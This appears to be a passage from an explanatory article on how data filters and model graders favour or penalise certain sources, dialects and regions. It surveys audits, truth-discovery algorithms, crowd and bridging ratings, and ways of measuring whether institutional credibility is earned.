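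Some other results show little or no preference for power and privilege. All ten filters preferred individuals' pages to organisations' pages, and a country's filter scores had no significant link to its gross domestic product. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored only slightly lower. Geography mattered more, with one language detector removing pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. The Eastern Asian pages contained more paragraphs that the detectors did not recognise as English, either because they mixed languages or because the software misread foreign names.

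#### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Both studies examined filters from 2023 or earlier. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to remove it than to remove the variety associated with white Americans. African American Language made up about 0.03 per cent of documents in a sample of FineWeb but only 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier had selected for educational value.

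The figures depend on software that detects African American Language, and it often makes mistakes. Annotators who speak the variety checked texts the software had flagged in another corpus. They found identifiable features of it in fewer than a third of the texts flagged with at least 80 per cent confidence. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The comparison of filters used the same 80 per cent threshold, so part of what the filters disfavoured was probably spam.

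*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that remove harmful text, using about 73,000 sentences that at least one of them had flagged. One filter, a blocklist of sexual words, had flagged 77 per cent of the sentences that mention transgender people, compared with 49 per cent of those that mention people who are not transgender. It had flagged 61 per cent of the sentences that mention women and 47 per cent of those that mention men. The other filters mostly lacked this pattern, so the blocklist seems to be the cause. Two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged, although the sample deliberately included many cases on which the filters disagreed.

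Quality filters remove much more than blocklists, which attract attention because their mistakes are easy to see. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measured the share of mentions of named people and places that each kind of filter deleted. A blocklist deleted between 1 and 4.2 per cent, while classifiers that compare pages with a high-quality reference set deleted between 11.2 and 44.6 per cent.

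### What trained models already prefer

Developers increasingly use language models to grade training data, so the models' own preferences matter too. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product and asked which value was right. The models could not have learned the answer in training, so any change in their answers when the researchers added an invented source to each table had to come from the type of source. Eleven of the 13 models ranked governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, so popularity affected their judgement of credibility.

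Repetition could reverse this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a claim from social media and presented the claim in three ways:

- Two different users each supplied the claim in a separate table. All the models now favoured the claim over the government's, an average shift of 34 percentage points.
- One user's table appeared twice. The shift was 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence.
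- A single table named both users. The shift was only 6 points, and the models kept their preference for the government.

The models were evidently responding to repeated text rather than to the number of separate sources, the same mistake that deduplication can only partly correct. Telling the models to ignore repetition did not help enough. Training one small model further and telling it to consider credibility removed 79 per cent of the repetition effect and kept 72.5 per cent of the model's original preference for a named government source over an unnamed one.

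A known brand can also outweigh the evidence in an article. *Brand-as-Memory*, which found that a model's trust in eight news brands tracked their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, tested this with screenshots of news stories. The researchers showed a well-sourced version of each story and a version full of warning signs, both under different mastheads. In the model they studied most closely, the source outweighed the content by about 1.8 to 1. When asked whether the source was credible, the model still gave a dubious version under a respected masthead a score equivalent to an 83 per cent chance of "yes". A named author or a professional layout did not have this effect.

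The researchers think most of this trust is warranted. But the model overrated the *Daily Mail*. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the professional ratings, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 0.26 to 1.00 because the comparison covered only eight brands.

Most classifiers process a page's text without its logo, so a preference for scholarly style may affect training data more than a preference for particular outlets. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion with conflicting estimates from four sources. In one version, most sources put a company's customer retention at about 82 per cent, while an analyst who described a sound method put it at 49 per cent. The analyst also reported a confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03 per cent, which is impossible because the sample of 2,400 customers would give an interval about 4 points wide.

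All six models nearly always spotted the impossible statistics when they reviewed the claim alone, but they mostly failed to act on the error in the discussion. Across three subject areas, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones. Prompts that told the models to check the numbers either failed or made them distrust valid statistics too. Jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so the models could recognise an unsuitable method even though they ignored the numbers. A grader with this weakness would overrate any text that reads like a competent report, including a fraudulent study.

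### The loop between models and their training data

The usual way of building an educational classifier can carry these preferences into the next corpus. A large model grades a sample of pages on a scale of 0 to 5, a small classifier learns to imitate those grades, and the developer applies the classifier to the whole web. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to grade 100 pages by the same criteria as the large model. The human grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, so some of the classifier's errors came from the large model. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after a rewrite in Wikipedia style, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

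How far such a loop can go depends on what each generation filters. Let x be the share of institutional text in a corpus, and let g be how many times as much weight the grader gives to institutional text as to other text. Then

x / (1 − x) = g · (institutional text on the web / other text on the web)

If every generation of models filters the same web and gives institutional text the same relative weight g, the bias does not build up over generations. It can grow if models trained on more institutional text prefer it more strongly. Suppose institutional text makes up 20 per cent of the web and g = 1 + 2x, where x is its share of the grader's training data. The first grader, trained on the unfiltered web, has a g of 1.4 and raises the share to 26 per cent. The second, trained on the filtered text, raises it to 27.5 per cent, and the share levels off at about 28 per cent in later generations.

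The outcome is worse if models write much of the web. If each filtered corpus became the raw material for the next, a constant g of 1.4 would raise the share from 20 to 57 per cent in five generations. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured g. Developers can probably limit this loop by returning to text that no model wrote or selected.

### Truth discovery

One way to avoid relying on institutional reputation is to judge sources by their claims. Truth discovery, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu introduced under that name in 2007, starts from two assumptions that depend on each other: a claim is more believable if trustworthy sources make it, and a source is more trustworthy if it makes believable claims. An algorithm can start with equal trust in every source and then alternate between two steps. A simple version is

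belief(c) = total trust of the sources that make claim c / total trust of all sources that answer the same question

trust(s) = average belief in the claims that source s makes

Suppose five websites answer four questions about a medicine. Sites A and B are right every time. C, D and E each get a different one of the first three questions right, and on the other two, each gives a wrong answer that no other site gives. On the fourth question, C, D and E all give the same wrong answer, so a simple vote would choose it by three to two.

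| Round | Belief in the right answer to question 4 | Trust in A and B | Trust in C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 52% | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| After many rounds | 55% | 0.66 | 0.36 |

By the third round, the algorithm favours the right answer, although most of the sites give a different one. A and B gained trust because other sites confirmed their answers to the first three questions, while no two sites made the same mistake on those questions. The calculation does not take into account whether a hospital or a hobbyist runs A.

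#### Sources that copy each other

The method fails when sources copy one another. Suppose D and E reprint C's page, which is right on the first question and wrong on the other three. The algorithm counts their agreement as independent confirmation. Belief in the right answers to the three disputed questions falls from 40 per cent to 28 per cent, a larger error than a simple vote would produce. Trust in the copiers rises to 0.79, while trust in the two accurate sites settles at 0.46. Treating C, D and E as one source raises belief in the right answers to 82 per cent.

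To do this, the algorithm must detect which sources copied. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed in 2009 to look for shared mistakes, because accurate sources give the same right answers even without copying. Suppose two sites are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work independently, they give the same wrong answer 0.4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10). If one always copies the other, they do so 20 per cent of the time. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 50, compared with 1.25 for one shared right answer.

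This works less well for a widespread misconception. If nearly everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same answer, two independent sites will often share that mistake and look like copiers to the algorithm. Institutions that all relied on one flawed official figure would also look like copiers, but discounting them would be correct because their agreement does come from one source.

#### Knowledge-Based Trust

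Dong and colleagues at Google applied the idea to the web in 2015, in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. Their software extracted simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as a person, "nationality" and a country. A website's score is the estimated probability that a fact on the site is correct.

The main difficulty is that the extraction software sometimes misreads pages, and a site should not lose trust because of the software's mistakes. The team therefore estimated both whether a page states a claim and whether the claim is true. If several different extraction programs find the same claim on a page, the page probably states it, but if only one unreliable program finds it, that program probably made a mistake.

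"Knowledge-Based Trust" estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages from 2.8 billion extracted facts. The trust scores were only weakly related to popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent of sites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. An accurate site with few links could score well under this method, but not under centrality or TrustRank.

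However, the method covers only facts that fit the simple format. A site can get every birth date and capital city right and still mislead readers about vaccines. Many small sites are excluded because they have too few extractable facts to get a reliable score. The system also estimates which facts are true partly from how many sites agree, so copying between sites remains a problem.

### Ratings from balanced crowds

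Another remedy is to replace expert raters with ordinary people in politically equal numbers. In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites: 20 mainstream, 20 extremely partisan and 20 known for fake news. They gave each party the same say:

score = ½ · average rating by Democrats + ½ · average rating by Republicans

Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them far more than partisan or fake ones. When the two groups' ratings were weighted equally, all but one of the mainstream outlets scored above every partisan and fake outlet. These balanced scores correlated at 0.90 with the ratings of eight professional fact-checkers. This is some of the best evidence that the fact-checkers' ratings do not merely express one side's politics.

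The crowd was much worse at judging outlets it didn't know. People tend to distrust unfamiliar names, which helped in the experiment because most of the fake news sites were obscure. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people who did not know an outlet, the crowd became far less able to separate good sites from bad. But a training corpus contains thousands of accurate but obscure sites, which the same distrust would penalise. Politically balanced crowds can therefore correct for partisan bias, but they reintroduce a bias towards popular sites.

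### Bridging-based ranking

Balancing a crowd by party requires knowing each rater's politics. Bridging-based ranking infers the division from the ratings themselves and rewards items that people on both sides approve of. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections to posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then fits a table of predicted ratings with one row per user and one column per note, a technique called matrix factorisation:

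r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here r(u,n) is the predicted rating of note n by user u, and μ is the overall average. The user's intercept i(u) is higher for generous raters. The factors f(u) and f(n) are positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the model learns without political labels. Their product is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's intercept i(n) is the approval that remains after the model accounts for generosity and shared viewpoint, and the system uses it to rank the notes.

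Suppose 80 raters are on the left, with f(u) = −1, and 20 are on the right, with f(u) = +1. All are equally generous, and μ is 0.3.

| Note | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Simple average | f(n) | Intercept i(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bridging | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4 |

The one-sided note has the higher simple average because most of the raters are on the left. The formula attributes much of that note's support to viewpoint, which leaves an intercept of 0.2, half that of the bridging note. In the published version of the algorithm, a note needs an intercept of about 0.4 to appear publicly, so only the bridging note would appear. When the software fits the real table, it also penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes ratings to general approval only when viewpoint cannot explain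 them.

A developer could apply the same formula to outlets or articles and use the intercept as a credibility score. This would make it harder for one political camp to control the weights by supplying most of the raters. But the method removes only bias that divides the raters. If people on both sides overrate famous outlets or distrust clumsy English, the intercept includes that preference. A true claim that one side rejects also gets a low intercept, so the method measures broad acceptance and can give a high score to an error that both sides accept. The method also needs many ratings per item, which most web pages will never get.

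### Comparison within groups

Some bias arises when developers apply a single cutoff to groups whose scores are not comparable. For example, the DCLM classifier scores non-English hosts far higher than English ones, so a single cutoff would select almost entirely by language. A developer can avoid this by ranking each page only against others in the same language, region or subject.

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used a model to translate about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, then scored the translations with existing English classifiers. They trained a new classifier to predict these scores from the original text and kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of pages in each language, which preserved the original balance between languages. Language models trained on these pages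 performed about as well as models trained on pages selected by earlier multilingual filters, and did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

Equal quotas correct how much text each language gets, but not the standard for choosing it. The scores still come from an English classifier, which may undervalue, say, a respected style of essay in another language. Equal quotas also work well only if each group has a similar proportion of good pages. If 30 per cent of one group's pages are sound but only 5 per cent of another's are, and the top tenth of each is kept, at least half of the pages kept from the second group will be unsound. Ranking within very small groups makes this more likely.

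### Audits of what a filter removes

Developers usually examine what a filter keeps, but its mistakes about small or unfamiliar sources are in what it removes. An audit could work like this:

1. Record the removal rate of each filter separately, by language, region, subject and type of source. Stranisci and colleagues could trace the excess among transgender people and women to one blocklist only because they had separate results for each filter.
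2. Compare groups within the same subject. Lucy and colleagues found that subject often explained more of a page's quality score than location did, so raw differences between regions can mislead.
3. Draw a random sample of removed pages from each group and have people read them without knowing the source. With 300 pages per group, the estimated share of wrongly removed pages is accurate to within about 6 percentage points.
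4. Adjust the filter that causes the excess, and repeat.

The readers in the third step should include people who know the group's language and circumstances, because they may recognise value that others miss. They should also check claims, since a removed page can be fluent and sincere but still wrong.

### Earned trust and shared error

There is a good case for favouring institutions. A hospital or an established newspaper has editors, legal liability and a reputation to lose, and it may have gained its standing by being right for decades. Someone who knows nothing else about a medical claim should trust a national health agency over a random blog. Giving both the same weight to avoid bias would probably make a model less accurate. The agreement between Republicans, Democrats and fact-checkers in Pennycook and Rand's study also suggests that much of the trust in mainstream outlets does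 not depend on the views of any one group of raters.

Institutions learn from each other, so their agreement can come from a single mistake. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that Covid-19 was not airborne, and many health agencies and newspapers repeated it. Some aerosol specialists disagreed from the start, and the organisation later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A filter that scored pages by institutional agreement at the time would have given pages repeating the error more weight than the specialists' pages. Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture them and that marginalised people can be more credible about their own circumstances than official sources.

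Both arguments can be right about different subjects, so the question needs measurement. Let c(d) be a document's credibility score, on a scale where 0.8 means that 80 per cent of its checkable claims should be true, and let a(d) be the proportion that turn out to be true. The unearned part of an institution's advantage is

excess = average of (c − a) for institutional sources − average of (c − a) for other sources

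If the excess is zero, the institutions' higher scores are justified. If it is positive, the scores contain institutional bias. If it is negative, the signal underrates institutions.

| Source | Average score | Claims that prove true | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 0.90 | 85% | +0.05 |
| Independent sites | 0.40 | 75% | −0.35 |

In this invented example, institutions are 10 points more accurate but score 50 points higher, so 40 of those points are excess. The developer should still favor institutions, but much less.

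If fact-checkers or official bodies decide which claims are true, any error they share with the institutions will be counted as accurate. Better evidence comes from claims that have since been settled by other means, such as a replication, a court record, a physical measurement or the outcome of a forecast, with the credibility scores fixed beforehand. The claims should be a random sample, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already controversial, and assessors should not see the source. Detecting a difference between 85 and 75 per cent accuracy takes about 250 independent claims from each group, which is affordable for one subject but expensive across hundreds.

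A cheaper method is to show raters the same article under different publications' names, as *Brand-as-Memory* did with a model. This shows how much raters rely on the name, but not whether the publication deserves that trust.

Existing accuracy benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a sample. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, and found that 8.4 per cent of them refer to the Global South. Without the questions about Colombia, which mostly ask for the founding dates of its towns, the share is 5.4 per cent. A filter could therefore remove much of the accurate text about Africa or South Asia and hardly change the SimpleQA score.
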